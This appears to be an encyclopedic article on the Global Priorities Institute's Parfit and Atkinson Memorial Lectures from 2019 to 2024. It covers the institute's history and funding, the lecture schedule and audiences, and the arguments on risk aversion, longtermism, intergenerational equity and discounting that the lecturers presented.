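# The Parfit and Atkinson Memorial Lectures of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, 2019 to 2024

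## What were the lectures, who ran them and whom did they reach?

The Parfit and Atkinson Memorial Lectures are two series of public lectures that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford set up in 2018. The philosophy series is named after the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, and the economics series after Tony Atkinson, who studied inequality. GPI held five lectures in each series between 2019 and 2024, most of them about risk, inequality or future generations. The speakers were professors from other universities, and several questioned assumptions on which much of GPI's own research relied.

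### The institute and the ideas behind it

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in January 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its own history describes its mission as work on "deeply unresolved questions" that matter to people who want to do the most good, "where good is understood in impartial terms", meaning that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it. GPI used the term "global priorities research" for academic work on how to do the most good with limited resources. Its research drew on philosophy and economics, and later also on psychology.

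Philosophers founded the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), and its work in economics developed more slowly. According to its 2018–19 report, GPI had no economists among its post-doctoral researchers. The first two full-time ones arrived in autumn 2020. In those early years, the Atkinson lecture was probably among the more visible parts of GPI's work in economics.

The question came out of effective altruism, a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most and do it. GPI had close ties to the movement. William MacAskill, one of its founders, worked at GPI, and from 2021 the institute shared an office building with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

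By the end of 2018 GPI had also picked longtermism as its main theme. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. The usual argument is that if humanity lasts even as long as a typical species, future people will vastly outnumber the living, so a small improvement in their prospects could outweigh a large improvement in ours. This follows only if their welfare counts as much as ours and we can predict what will help them. Longtermists often give priority to existential threats, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. GPI did not require its staff to hold this view. David Thorstad, one of its philosophers, argued in a 2021 working paper that options good enough to justify a strong form of longtermism are rare.

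Most of the money that can be traced came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with its own committee for supporting effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* (2018) records a first grant of £2,410,953 (about $3.1 million) over five years. Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant, of $3,298,715, in 2020 and lists four more from 2021 to October 2023, for a total of about $17.6 million. Private donors also mattered, especially early on. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, an entry on the movement's main discussion site, mentions two philanthropists who pledged £2 million at the start, and by late 2019 GPI reported £3 million in private gifts and £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy. All six Open Philanthropy grants were for general support, and GPI published no figure for what the lectures cost.

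### Why Parfit and Atkinson

Parfit and Atkinson spent much of their careers in Oxford and died in the first days of January 2017, a year before GPI opened.

Parfit was the more obvious choice. According to the British Academy's memoir, *Derek Parfit* (2020), he was born in Chengdu to medical missionaries and eventually succeeded Bernard Williams as Britain's leading moral philosopher. His 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* made the ethics of future people a subject in its own right. Two of the five lectures in his name take up ideas he made famous: the non-identity problem (a puzzle about choices that change who is born) and the view that gains matter more the worse off their recipient is. He was still an odd namesake for a public lecture. Oxford Literary Festival's *Parfit* (2024) reports that his biographer, David Edmonds, calls him the most famous philosopher nobody has heard of, a great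 moral thinker who was never a public intellectual.

Atkinson (1944–2017) was a Fellow of Nuffield College for over two decades and its Warden, or head, from 1994 to 2005. The three Oxford bodies that held a recent conference in his memory count him among the most influential scholars of inequality (DSPI, INET Oxford and Nuffield College, 2026). Hilary Greaves, the philosopher who was GPI's first director, explained why GPI had named a lecture after him when she introduced the 2019 speaker. She called Atkinson "a towering figure in economics" who worked on inequality and on large questions of social welfare, and said he would have been "an extremely natural collaborator for GPI" had he lived longer (Fleurbaey, 2019, transcript).

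The speaker that day, the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who had been Atkinson's friend, gave a more careful and, it seems, fairer account of how Atkinson's work related to the far future. He said the far future was not really Atkinson's field, since Atkinson cared more about redistribution, but that his tools turned out to suit it very well. Fleurbaey built much of the lecture on a formula of Atkinson's for weighing gains to rich and poor.

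### The lectures

The table gives the ten lectures in order of date.

| Date | Series | Speaker | University | Title or subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2019 | Parfit | Lara Buchak | University of California, Berkeley | *Should effective altruism focus on global health or existential threats?* |
| 11 June 2019 | Atkinson | Marc Fleurbaey | Princeton University | *Valuing (far) future generations* |
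| 14 June 2021 | Parfit | Orri Stefánsson | Stockholm University | *Should welfare equality be a global priority?* |
| 17 June 2021 | Atkinson | Charles I. Jones | Stanford University | *The Past and Future of Economic Growth: A Semi-Endogenous Perspective* |
| 13 June 2022 | Atkinson | Ingela Alger | Toulouse School of Economics | Moral motives |
| 16 June 2022 | Parfit | Jeffrey Sanford Russell | University of Southern California | *Problems for Intergenerational Equity* |
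| 9 June 2023 | Atkinson | Christian Gollier | Toulouse School of Economics | *The economics of discounting and carbon valuation under deep uncertainties* |
| 13 June 2023 | Parfit | Katie Steele | Australian National University | *Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation* |
| 16 May 2024 | Atkinson | Daron Acemoglu | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | *Reclaiming humanity in the age of AI* |
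| 12 June 2024 | Parfit | Theron Pummer | University of St Andrews | *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* |

The Global Priorities Institute's event list has no lecture in either series for 2020, and GPI documented no reason. The pandemic is the obvious guess, though GPI still held other events that year. It ran a seminar series in the weeks when a lecture would normally have taken place, with the philosopher John Broome among the speakers (Global Priorities Institute, *Global Priorities Seminar*, 2020), and held an online workshop in December.

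The Atkinson series also began a year earlier than the table shows. Yew-Kwang Ng, a welfare economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, gave the first lecture on 22 February 2018, when GPI was a few weeks old. Its title was *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare: Two Priorities for Effective Altruism*. Greaves convened it with Michelle Hutchinson, who had worked to set GPI up, and Oxford's Department of Economics, which continued to co-organise the series.

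Ng's abstract, in the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, starts from the premise that effective altruism should promote aggregate welfare, the sum of how well all lives go, animals included. One priority is to make extinction less likely, because it would forfeit an enormous amount of future welfare. Ng held that people can reduce this risk, for instance by protecting the environment. If humanity survives, it could also use brain stimulation and genetic engineering to become far happier, so the future may be much better than the present as well as very long. The lecture also considered whether artificial intelligence might soon threaten human survival. The other priority is to reduce animal suffering, some of which people could prevent at low cost to themselves, or even at a saving.

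The case about extinction relies on the full premise, because it has to treat the absence of happy future people as a loss, and many philosophers deny that it is one. The case about animals relies on much less of the premise. Anyone who thinks animal suffering is bad, and accepts that some of it can be prevented without giving anything up, has a reason to prevent it, whatever they think about adding up welfare across time.

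### Whom the lectures were for

GPI wanted to reach academics first, an idea older than the institute itself. In *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris (2017) compared the plan for GPI with the rise of neoliberalism, which was a fringe movement within economics in the 1940s and 1950s but dominated public policy by the 1980s. They attributed this rise partly to its leaders' heavy investment in training academics. Hutchinson hoped to get a different set of ideas heard in universities. By November 2018, GPI was saying openly that it aimed to found an academic field, so that governments and international bodies would eventually base their decisions on what improves the world most. It announced the two lecture series in the same update, together with doctoral scholarships also named after Parfit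 and Atkinson.

Greaves told the 2019 audience that one purpose of the series was to get people with the right tools in economics and philosophy to take up GPI's questions. In the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's standard notice, *The Parfit Memorial Lectures*, the stated aim is to "encourage research among academic philosophers". The standard Atkinson notices use the same sentence but refer to economists instead.

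The practical arrangements also suggest an academic audience. The lectures took place on weekday afternoons in university lecture theatres, often around the time of GPI's academic workshops. Fleurbaey spoke the day before a workshop on the economics of catastrophe, and Pummer the day before the fourteenth Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research. The two 2021 lectures took place during a four-week programme for 26 early-career researchers. Fleurbaey plainly expected economists in the room, since he apologised to the specialists for going over the reasons for discounting and assumed that many listeners already knew Atkinson's formula.

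It is harder to tell whether the lectures recruited anyone. Some speakers already had links to GPI. Stefánsson was a regular visitor, GPI had circulated a paper by Jones in 2020, and Pummer had edited a book on effective altruism with Greaves five years before lecturing. Their invitations look more like recognition than recruitment.

### Who could listen, and who did

The general public could also attend. Valerie and Tremlett (2025), in *EA Organization Updates*, a monthly round-up for the effective altruism movement, advertised the 2025 lectures as free and open to all, and earlier notices also invited people to register. Access widened during the pandemic. Jones's lecture was entirely online (Oxford Department of Economics, *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2021*, 2021), as was Stefánsson's. GPI kept the online option afterwards. *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2022* (Global Priorities Institute, 2022)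 and the notices for the two lectures in 2023 and the two in 2024 all offered attendance in Oxford or online.

Recordings and a transcript made some of the lectures available to people who did not attend. The Faculty of Philosophy links to videos of the first four Parfit lectures, along with Russell's handout and the working paper behind Stefánsson's talk. GPI put a full transcript of Fleurbaey's lecture on its website, including the audience questions. EA Talks, a podcast that mostly republishes talks from effective altruism conferences, carried the audio of Fleurbaey's 2019 lecture, *Valuing (far) future generations*, so a lecture meant for economists could also reach people deciding where to donate. The podcast also carried audio from other GPI events, such as a 2022 workshop talk by the philosopher Teruji Thomas.

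GPI had reasons to want effective altruists as a second audience. In its 2020–21 report, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, it worried that its research might become too "ivory-tower", and noted that several of its routes to influence ran through the movement, which also supplied many of its job candidates. But the report lists the lectures with workshops, academic visitors and scholarships, as outreach to scholars. To reach effective altruists, GPI planned conference talks, podcasts and short summaries of papers. The Forum's entry on GPI lists dozens of posts, many of them paper summaries, but none has either lecture series in its title.

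GPI published no attendance figures for any of the ten lectures, so any estimate of their audience is a guess. The closest it came was a remark in one report that the 2021 audiences gave "strongly positive feedback". In the same report, GPI gave exact numbers for workshop participants (61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside GPI over three workshops). It also admitted that it had no agreed measures of its progress, and that a project to design some had stalled when its research manager resigned.

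The titles are another clue to the intended audience. Only the titles of the first lecture in each series, Ng's and Buchak's, mention effective altruism. Later notices still described GPI's subject as the use of evidence and reasoning to find "the most effective ways to improve the world", which is nearly a definition of effective altruism. Speakers usually choose their own titles, and no document shows GPI steering them, so the change may not reflect a decision to present the ideas to academics without the movement's label.

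### What followed

Both series ran once more in June 2025. Jacob Nebel of Princeton gave the Parfit lecture on the 16th, on the ethics of creating people, and Jeffrey Ely of Northwestern gave the Atkinson lecture two days later, on natural selection and AI. Including Ng's, there were thirteen lectures. GPI closed about six weeks later. It gave no reason on its farewell page, and said only that a community of interested researchers would carry on many threads of the work.

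The Parfit series already had a new host in the Uehiro Oxford Institute, Oxford's centre for practical ethics. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *The 2025 Parfit Memorial Lecture* (2025) lists the institute as joint organiser with GPI, and the Faculty of Philosophy describes it as continuing the series. It is unclear how often the lecture will be held. The Faculty still calls it annual, while Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) describes it as "held biannually". This probably means every two years, since the strict meaning, twice a year, does not fit a series with a single lecture in 2025. The next lecture would then be in 2027, but the institute has not confirmed this, and in November 2026 its home page listed no Parfit lecture among its upcoming events. The annual report also contains the only audience figure for either series, which is more than 700 views of Nebel's recording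 in its first ten months or so. That is a respectable number for a technical talk in moral philosophy, though not a mass audience.

The Atkinson series may have stopped. Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025) still described it as annual, weeks before GPI, its co-founder, closed. There is no sign of a lecture in 2026, and nobody has announced a successor to GPI as the department's partner. The Atkinson Conference at Nuffield College in September 2026 was a separate event with different organisers, on economic and social inequality, the field Atkinson was known for.

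## Should someone who wants to do good avoid long shots?

Three of the five Parfit lectures between 2019 and 2024 were about risk. The first, by Lara Buchak, considered a choice that donors in effective altruism face. They can fund mosquito nets, which will almost certainly do a moderate amount of good, or work against an existential threat, which will probably achieve nothing but could do enormous good. Jeffrey Sanford Russell later asked how counting every generation equally affects reasoning about risk, and Katie Steele asked whether morality favours caution at all.

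### Expected value

The usual way to compare such options is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme is certain to produce 1,000 units of good, while another has a 1% chance of producing 1,000,000 and otherwise produces nothing. The second has an expected value of 10,000, so it counts as ten times better than the first despite its 99% chance of failure.

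Real long shots can have far lower odds. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, describe a donor, Evie, whose $1,000 has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing human extinction. For her donation to have the higher expected value, the future must be worth more than a trillion trillion times what the same money would achieve in global health. Longtermists can think it is, because so many people might live in it. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls a decision theory "fanatical" when low-probability outcomes dominate its recommendations, and considers this a problem for expected value.

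Greaves and colleagues report, on what they admit is anecdotal evidence, that many donors in Evie's position prefer global health and say the alternative is too risky. Buchak had worked out in detail what this objection could mean. It supports the mosquito nets much less than these donors would expect.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

In the lecture, of which the Global Priorities Institute (2019) published a transcript, Buchak treated a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus some chances of doing better. Expected value gives each possible improvement a weight equal to its probability, p. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is a function that reflects how much someone cares about what happens only in the better cases. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one:

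value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person's function lies below that line, as r(p) = p² does, so the less likely an improvement is, the larger the proportion of its weight it loses. With this function, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.0001, and the long shot above is worth 100 units, a tenth of the certain programme.

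When there are more than two outcomes, each step up from the worst gets its own weight. Buchak used an example with two dollars and two charities, each with an even and independent chance of doing 1 or 3 units of good per dollar. Giving both dollars to one charity will do 2 or 6 units, while giving a dollar to each will do 2, 4 or 6. Both plans have an expected value of 4, but with r(p) = p² the first is worth 3 and the second 3.25. Buchak offered this as a reason for splitting donations. It is hard to justify splitting by expected value when a charity can use its second dollar as well as its first.

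The theory changes how much weight better outcomes get in the decision but leaves their value the same, so the hundredth life saved is worth no less than the first. Buchak argues that values and probabilities do not settle how to balance two virtues, prudence (making sure that things do not go too badly) and venturesomeness (keeping some chance that they go very well). Reasonable people can balance them differently.

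### Insurance and lottery tickets

The figure of 100 units, which seems to favour the nets, comes from applying r to the difference the donor makes. Someone who cares how the world goes should instead apply r to the world as a whole, which favours the long shot.

Suppose the world is worth 1,000,000 units if humanity survives and nothing if it does not, and the chance of survival is 90%. With r(p) = p², the prospect is worth 810,000. A programme that raises the chance to 91% makes it worth 828,100, a gain of 18,100. The gain in expected value is only 10,000, so risk aversion makes the programme look better. A health programme that adds 1,000 units whatever happens is still worth 1,000 under risk aversion. On these numbers, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point beats the health programme whenever the initial chance is above about 4.5%.

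Buchak explained the reversal by distinguishing two kinds of long shot. "Existential insurance" makes an unlikely disaster, such as nuclear war, even less likely. An "existential lottery ticket" raises a small chance of something wonderful, such as colonising other galaxies. If insurance, a ticket and a health programme with a sure benefit all have the same expected value, a risk-averse donor ranks them in the order insurance, health, ticket, because insurance adds value where things would otherwise go worst. A risk-seeking donor ranks them in the opposite order, so neither donor puts the health programme first.

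### Can donors care about their own difference?

Evie could reply that she wants her own gift to do some good and is averse to the risk that it will do none. Greaves and colleagues argue that this preference conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever is better.

In one of their arguments, a donor chooses between two options whose results depend on a coin toss. If she does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world will be worth 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so the world will be worth 10 or slightly more than 20. Both options give an even chance of ending at 10, and B's other outcome is better than A's, so anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. But a donor who is averse to risk in her own contribution prefers A, because it is certain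 to add 10, while B has an even chance of adding nothing. With r(p) = p², she prefers A until B adds 40 on tails.

Their other argument involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both donors choose risky projects, four people live and nobody suffers the harm. But if each dislikes risk in his own contribution enough, both choose safe projects, which together also save four lives but do the harm twice. For a movement of many donors, this seems the more damaging of the two arguments, because donors together can take risks that look bad to each of them alone.

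Greaves and colleagues do not conclude that it is wrong to want to make a difference. They allow that the wish might come from something else, such as wanting a meaningful life, but donors who have it should not mistake it for concern about how the world goes.

### Ambiguity, and choosing for other people

Ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities, supports the nets better. Buchak supposed that nobody knows exactly how much an insurance programme lowers the risk of a disaster. The reduction might be one percentage point, but it could be zero or two. If the disaster would do 200 units of harm, the programme's expected value is between 0 and 4. An ambiguity-averse donor gives more weight to the low end. If the donor puts three-quarters of the weight on 0 and the rest on 4, the programme is worth 1, while a health programme with a known benefit of 2 keeps its full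 value. The same reasoning counts against lottery tickets. A donor averse to both risk and ambiguity will rank the tickets last, and will choose between nets and insurance according to which aversion is stronger.

Buchak then asked which of these attitudes a person should have when the choice affects others. On risk, she answered that they should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. In her example, an acquaintance hurts his shoulder playing basketball, and the cause may be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat relieves a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice does nothing for a spasm and helps a pulled muscle a little. Buchak thought people may gamble on heat for their own shoulders, but should put ice on the acquaintance's unless they know that he would prefer the gamble. If the heat causes him intense pain, the chance that it might have helped is a poor excuse.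 Nobody knows the risk attitudes of future people, and there will be a great many of them, so decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious.

The shoulder example may not be the best test, however. Applying the heat causes the intense pain, while applying the ice at worst fails to relieve a moderate pain. Our reaction may reflect the moral difference between causing and allowing harm more than any view about risk.

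Others doubt the principle itself. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) also separates choices for oneself from choices for others but draws the opposite conclusion, that people choosing for others should drop risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. Ordinary opinion does not settle the matter, because people disagree. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people to choose between a likelier rescue of fewer people and a less likely rescue of more, and found wide variation, including people who were neutral about risk or sought it. Buchak could accept this finding, since on her view a sizeable cautious minority is enough to rule out a gamble on a stranger's behalf, but it makes it harder to claim that everyone already favours caution. She is still developing the idea, and in the abstract of a July 2026 talk she closely connects taking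 risks for another person with distributing benefits and burdens across people (Buchak 2026).

Buchak reached a different and more tentative conclusion about ambiguity. She could find no matching complaint that someone could make against a decision-maker who uses the middle of a range of probabilities instead of the most pessimistic one. Ambiguity aversion is about how beliefs relate to evidence, whereas risk aversion is about how to weigh things that may happen to people. She therefore recommended caution about risk and neutrality about ambiguity, which again ranks insurance first, then health, then the ticket. (Fleurbaey also expressed doubts about ambiguity aversion in his Atkinson lecture, less than three weeks later.) Buchak said that a health programme would need a clearly higher expected value to beat insurance, not that the audience should stop funding health. She was less definite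 in the article based on the lecture, where she left open whether donors should use their own attitudes, the recipients' or some objective standard, and allowed that there might be a good case for ambiguity aversion too.

### Could caution favour extinction?

Buchak's argument for insurance assumes that the insured event is the worst thing that can happen. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) drops this assumption for extinction, since some futures would be worse than extinction. Preventing extinction makes very good futures more likely, but also very bad ones.

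Pettigrew's model has four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. A long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ of these years and has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A long miserable future is worth minus 10¹⁹ and has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Extinction within a century has a probability of 1%, and a mediocre future is by far the most likely. A donation can lower or raise the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities change in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction by that amount has an expected value of about a billion years of extremely happy life.

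Now suppose the donor has r(p) = p^1.5, a fairly moderate level of caution at which an even chance of 100 of something is worth about as much as a sure 35. The weight of the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, up from a hundredth, so the donor should pay to hasten extinction.

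Pettigrew goes further and argues that even donors who are not risk-averse may have to act this way, because they should respect the attitudes of everyone affected. He accepts only a weaker version of Buchak's principle. He thinks that if there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would reject a risk, that person's attitude should not decide the matter, but that the attitudes of risk-averse people should get extra weight when a choice could harm people. For example, if three of eight roped climbers would rather turn back than risk serious injury, their leader should turn back. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, a donor who follows this rule may end up with a cautious r whatever her own temperament.

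Pettigrew stays neutral on whether to accept the conclusion or treat it as a refutation of the longtermist's way of measuring goodness. There is reason to question the numbers first. The result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but at this level of caution it fails if the happy future is more than about two and a half times as good as the model assumes, or if enough of the money goes to improving the future as well as prolonging it. It also depends heavily on the odds of the miserable future, which are a guess. If that future were ten times less likely, the happy one would again have about twice the weight of the miserable one. The model does show that caution doesn't automatically favor preventing extinction.

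Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) criticize the argument about other people's attitudes in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, published in the same issue of *The Monist* as Pettigrew's paper. They dispute that a donor needs to consider those attitudes at all, and argue that a version of the non-identity problem undermines the case for considering future people's attitudes. The donor's choice partly determines who will exist, so it is unclear whose attitudes the donor is supposed to respect. If this is right, it also weakens Buchak's argument for extra caution on behalf of future generations.

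### Steele's benchmark

Steele's lecture, *Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation* (2023), offers a way to keep some moral role for caution without ordinary risk aversion. Steele first sets aside the trivial sense in which caution just means describing and valuing consequences correctly, for instance by giving terrible suffering its full badness. Caution in that sense is clearly a moral reason. Risk aversion goes beyond this, and Steele argues that in its usual forms it is not a convincing moral reason for choice.

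A rescue example shows why someone might agree. A hundred people are trapped. One method will certainly save 48 of them, chosen by lot. The other has a 50% chance of saving all 100 and otherwise saves nobody. With r(p) = p², a risk-averse rescuer values the second method the same as saving 25 people for certain, and so chooses the first. But each trapped person has a 48% chance of living under the first method and a 50% chance under the second. Since each faces only two outcomes, life and death, even the most cautious of them has reason to prefer the second. By being cautious about the total number saved, the rescuer slightly lowers everyone's chance of living.

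Steele's replacement is an "aspirational benchmark", a level of achievement from which to count gains and losses. The benchmark also affects how much weight they get. The abstract doesn't specify the weighting, so suppose that each life short of the benchmark counts double. If the benchmark is 40 lives saved, the certain method scores 8. The gamble scores either 60 or minus 80, which averages minus 10, so the certain method is better. If the benchmark is saving everyone, neither method can exceed it. The certain method then scores minus 104 and the gamble averages minus 100, so the gamble is better.

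In this example, the rescuer has a reason for caution only when the benchmark lies between the best and worst outcomes, and the higher aspiration removes that reason. Much therefore depends on what makes a benchmark the right one. A promise to get at least 40 people out might justify a benchmark of 40, but merely describing the choice in a certain way should not, although descriptions do affect people. In prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight. Steele and Yeo (2025), in *Psychological Choice Theory and Moral Reasoning*, discussed the dispute over whether this theory explains our intuitions about doing and allowing harm. A benchmark that is only a habit of thought would explain why people feel cautious without giving them a moral reason to be. Even a well-founded benchmark of 40 leads the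 rescuer to a method that gives every trapped person a lower chance of rescue, so Steele's view is still open to the objection to ordinary risk aversion in this case.

### Counting every generation equally

In *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2022*, Russell (2022) challenges a premise that most participants in this debate share. The premise, Intergenerational Equity, is roughly that a benefit has the same moral weight whether it goes to someone living now or to a later generation. GPI advertised the lecture as *Problems for Intergenerational Equity*, but the podcast EA Talks carried it under the broader title *Problems for Impartiality* (Russell 2022). According to the abstract, the principle is widely accepted and an important part of the case for longtermism, but it has "weird and paradoxical consequences" for reasoning about value and risk in the very long run.

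Fanaticism is one possible source of such trouble. If equal benefits to each generation add up, and there is no limit to how many generations there might be, then there is no limit to how good the future might be. So for any chance, however tiny, some possible future is good enough that this chance of it outweighs a guaranteed benefit today.

There can also be a contradiction. The abstract gives no examples, but a simple one involves a fair coin tossed until it first lands heads. Suppose the number of tosses determines how long humanity lasts, and two plans would each give the same fixed benefit to some of the generations. The early plan helps the first generations, and the late plan helps the last ones.

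| Tosses | Probability | Generations in all | Early plan helps | Late plan helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 6 | 1 to 4 | 3 to 6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 14 | 1 to 8 | 7 to 14 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 30 | 1 to 16 | 15 to 30 |

The pattern continues without end. In every row the two plans help the same number of generations, so if all generations count equally, the plans are equally good however the coin lands. It seems to follow that they are equally good overall.

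The two plans can also be compared by each generation's chance of benefiting. The first generation is certain to benefit under the early plan but has only a 1/2 chance under the late one. The third generation's chances are 1/2 and 1/4, and the fifth's are 1/4 under both. No generation has a worse chance under the early plan, and infinitely many have twice the chance. So the early plan is better, which contradicts the first result. Expected value cannot settle which plan is better, because the expected number of generations helped is infinite under both.

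We have to reject one of the premises. We could give up equal treatment, for instance by discounting later benefits. That makes the early plan better and removes the conflict, but according to Russell's abstract, people have called denying equity "outrageous" and "reprehensible". We could instead deny that two plans are equally good whenever they are equally good however things turn out, though it is hard to see what else could make one of them better. It may be easier to deny that a plan is better when it improves some generations' chances and worsens nobody's. However, that principle is very plausible in ordinary cases, and it made the cautious rescuer's choice look wrong.

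The remaining option is to say that humanity cannot last beyond some maximum number of generations. The last generations then have no chance of benefiting under the early plan, and the contradiction disappears. Longtermists can accept such a limit, since even a billion years is long enough for their purposes. But they would have to be certain of it, because the paradox returns if they give even a tiny probability to the unlimited coin-toss future.

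## What do we owe to future people, and how much should their gains count?

Someone who counts every generation equally, as Russell's principle requires, can still value a future dollar less than a present one. If people a century from now are much richer than we are, an extra dollar will do less for them than for us. Economists allow for this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future benefits. In the 2019 Atkinson lecture, Marc Fleurbaey asked whether this method neglects distant generations, and defended it with some amendments.

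### Discounting and the Ramsey rule

Small differences in the discount rate have a large effect over a century. The table gives the present value of 1,000 units that arrive in 100 years, at each of the four rates Fleurbaey discussed.

| Yearly rate | Who used or favoured it | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Nicholas Stern, in a 2006 review of climate economics | 226 |
| 3% | The Obama administration, as its central value | 52 |
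| 4.5% | William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate policy | 12 |
| 7% | The first Trump administration | 1 |

Fleurbaey used Nordhaus's climate model to apply these rates to a drastic policy that ends emissions by 2030. Without discounting, the policy is an easy choice, because it has a small cost for most of this century and a very large benefit afterwards. At a discount rate of 4.5%, the benefit almost vanishes, and at 7% only the cost is visible on the graph.

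One reason to discount future benefits is that humanity might die out before they arrive, but Fleurbaey thought this risk justified only a very small rate. Nordhaus defends discounting by appealing to market interest rates, which reflect how people actually trade present money for future money. Fleurbaey sided with Stern's reply that people mostly save for their own purposes, such as old age, so their savings reveal little about what they think they owe to distant descendants.

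The better argument is that future people will probably be richer. It leads to a formula that bears the name of Frank Ramsey, who worked on the problem in the 1920s:

discount rate = pure time preference + inequality aversion × growth rate of consumption

Pure time preference discounts later welfare merely because it comes later. The second term discounts gains to future people for the same reason one might discount gains to rich people today.

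Inequality aversion here is the number a in the Atkinson social welfare function. The function values a person's consumption c at c^(1−a)/(1−a), or at the logarithm of c when a = 1, and adds up these values over everyone. An extra dollar has a weight of 1/c^a, so when a = 2, a dollar for someone who consumes twice as much counts for a quarter as much. If a = 2, consumption grows by 2% a year and there is no pure time preference, the discount rate is 4%. If consumption shrinks instead, the rate is negative, and a future dollar counts for more than a present one.

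### Catastrophes, present and future

The Ramsey rule works for small changes to an expected path, but Fleurbaey warned against using it for catastrophes. Those require the Atkinson function itself. When a is 1 or more in that function, the value of a life falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The economist Martin Weitzman drew a "dismal theorem" from this kind of reasoning. If a catastrophe can be bad without limit, even a small chance of one may justify almost any sacrifice now, and cost-benefit analysis no longer gives stable answers.

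Fleurbaey replied that nothing has infinite value or disvalue, and that death only shortens a life of finite value. He was less sure about suffering, but observed that people who have suffered terribly often seem to find compensation later. He therefore suggested adding a constant to consumption in the formula, which makes even total destitution only finitely bad. Hilary Greaves, who was in the audience, pointed out that it would be simpler to let inequality aversion vary with the level of consumption. Either change removes the infinity, though the disvalue can still be so large that the result depends heavily on guesses.

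Fleurbaey also made the more provocative claim that the world is already catastrophic. Extinction can't change past lives, so even extinction would affect only some of the people in history. If a catastrophe means that some people fare terribly, then the roughly 600 million people in deep poverty are living through one now, as are the victims of war. Greaves objected that extinction may affect far more people than poverty and war do, which would be a reason to worry more about extinction. Fleurbaey immediately agreed, so his claim still gives a reason to care about present poverty, but no longer a reason to rank it with extinction. But Greaves's objection counts people whom extinction would prevent from existing, and Theron Pummer's 2024 lecture casts doubt on whether we owe those people anything.

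Accounting for poverty also changes the climate calculation. Fleurbaey's group at Princeton kept Nordhaus's parameters, including his discounting, but added inequality within each of the model's twelve regions and assumed that the poor suffer more from climate damage. With these changes, the best policy in the model was to cut emissions about as urgently as Stern had recommended. This is a better argument against delay than disputing the discount rate, because people can accept Nordhaus's rate and still be persuaded, provided they agree that the damage will fall mainly on the poor.

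The lecture ended with a proposal about risk. Taking the expected value of the Atkinson sum means using one number for both inequality aversion and risk aversion, so Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber separate the two. For each possible future, they find the level of consumption that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the unequal distribution in that future. Only then do they apply people's attitudes to risk. Fleurbaey was not sure the idea would work, and it awkwardly requires an evaluator to consider all of human history, including the past.

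### When nobody knows how fast the economy will grow

In his 2023 lecture, Christian Gollier asked how "deep uncertainties" about civilisation, the climate and green technology affect the same formula (Global Priorities Institute, *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2023*, 2023). He set out the argument in more detail in a talk at Durham a month later and in a survey the next year.

Some of the old quarrel was about ethics. Gollier (2023), in *Measuring the Social Cost of Carbon under Uncertainty*, the Durham talk, breaks down the two famous rates:

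| | Pure time preference | Inequality aversion | Growth | Discount rate | Value of avoiding a tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 1.45 | 2.15% | 4.62% | about $20 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about $200 |

Gollier sets pure time preference at zero, and in his survey *Discounting* (Gollier 2024) he calls the alternative "collective racism towards future generations". He sets inequality aversion at 2, which he supports with a thought experiment. Croesus consumes twice as much as John, and a policy would take a dollar from John and give Croesus several. People who did not know which of the two they would be might demand at least four dollars for Croesus, which corresponds to an inequality aversion of 2. John represents us and Croesus our grandchildren, because consumption doubles in 35 years in an economy that grows by 2% a year.

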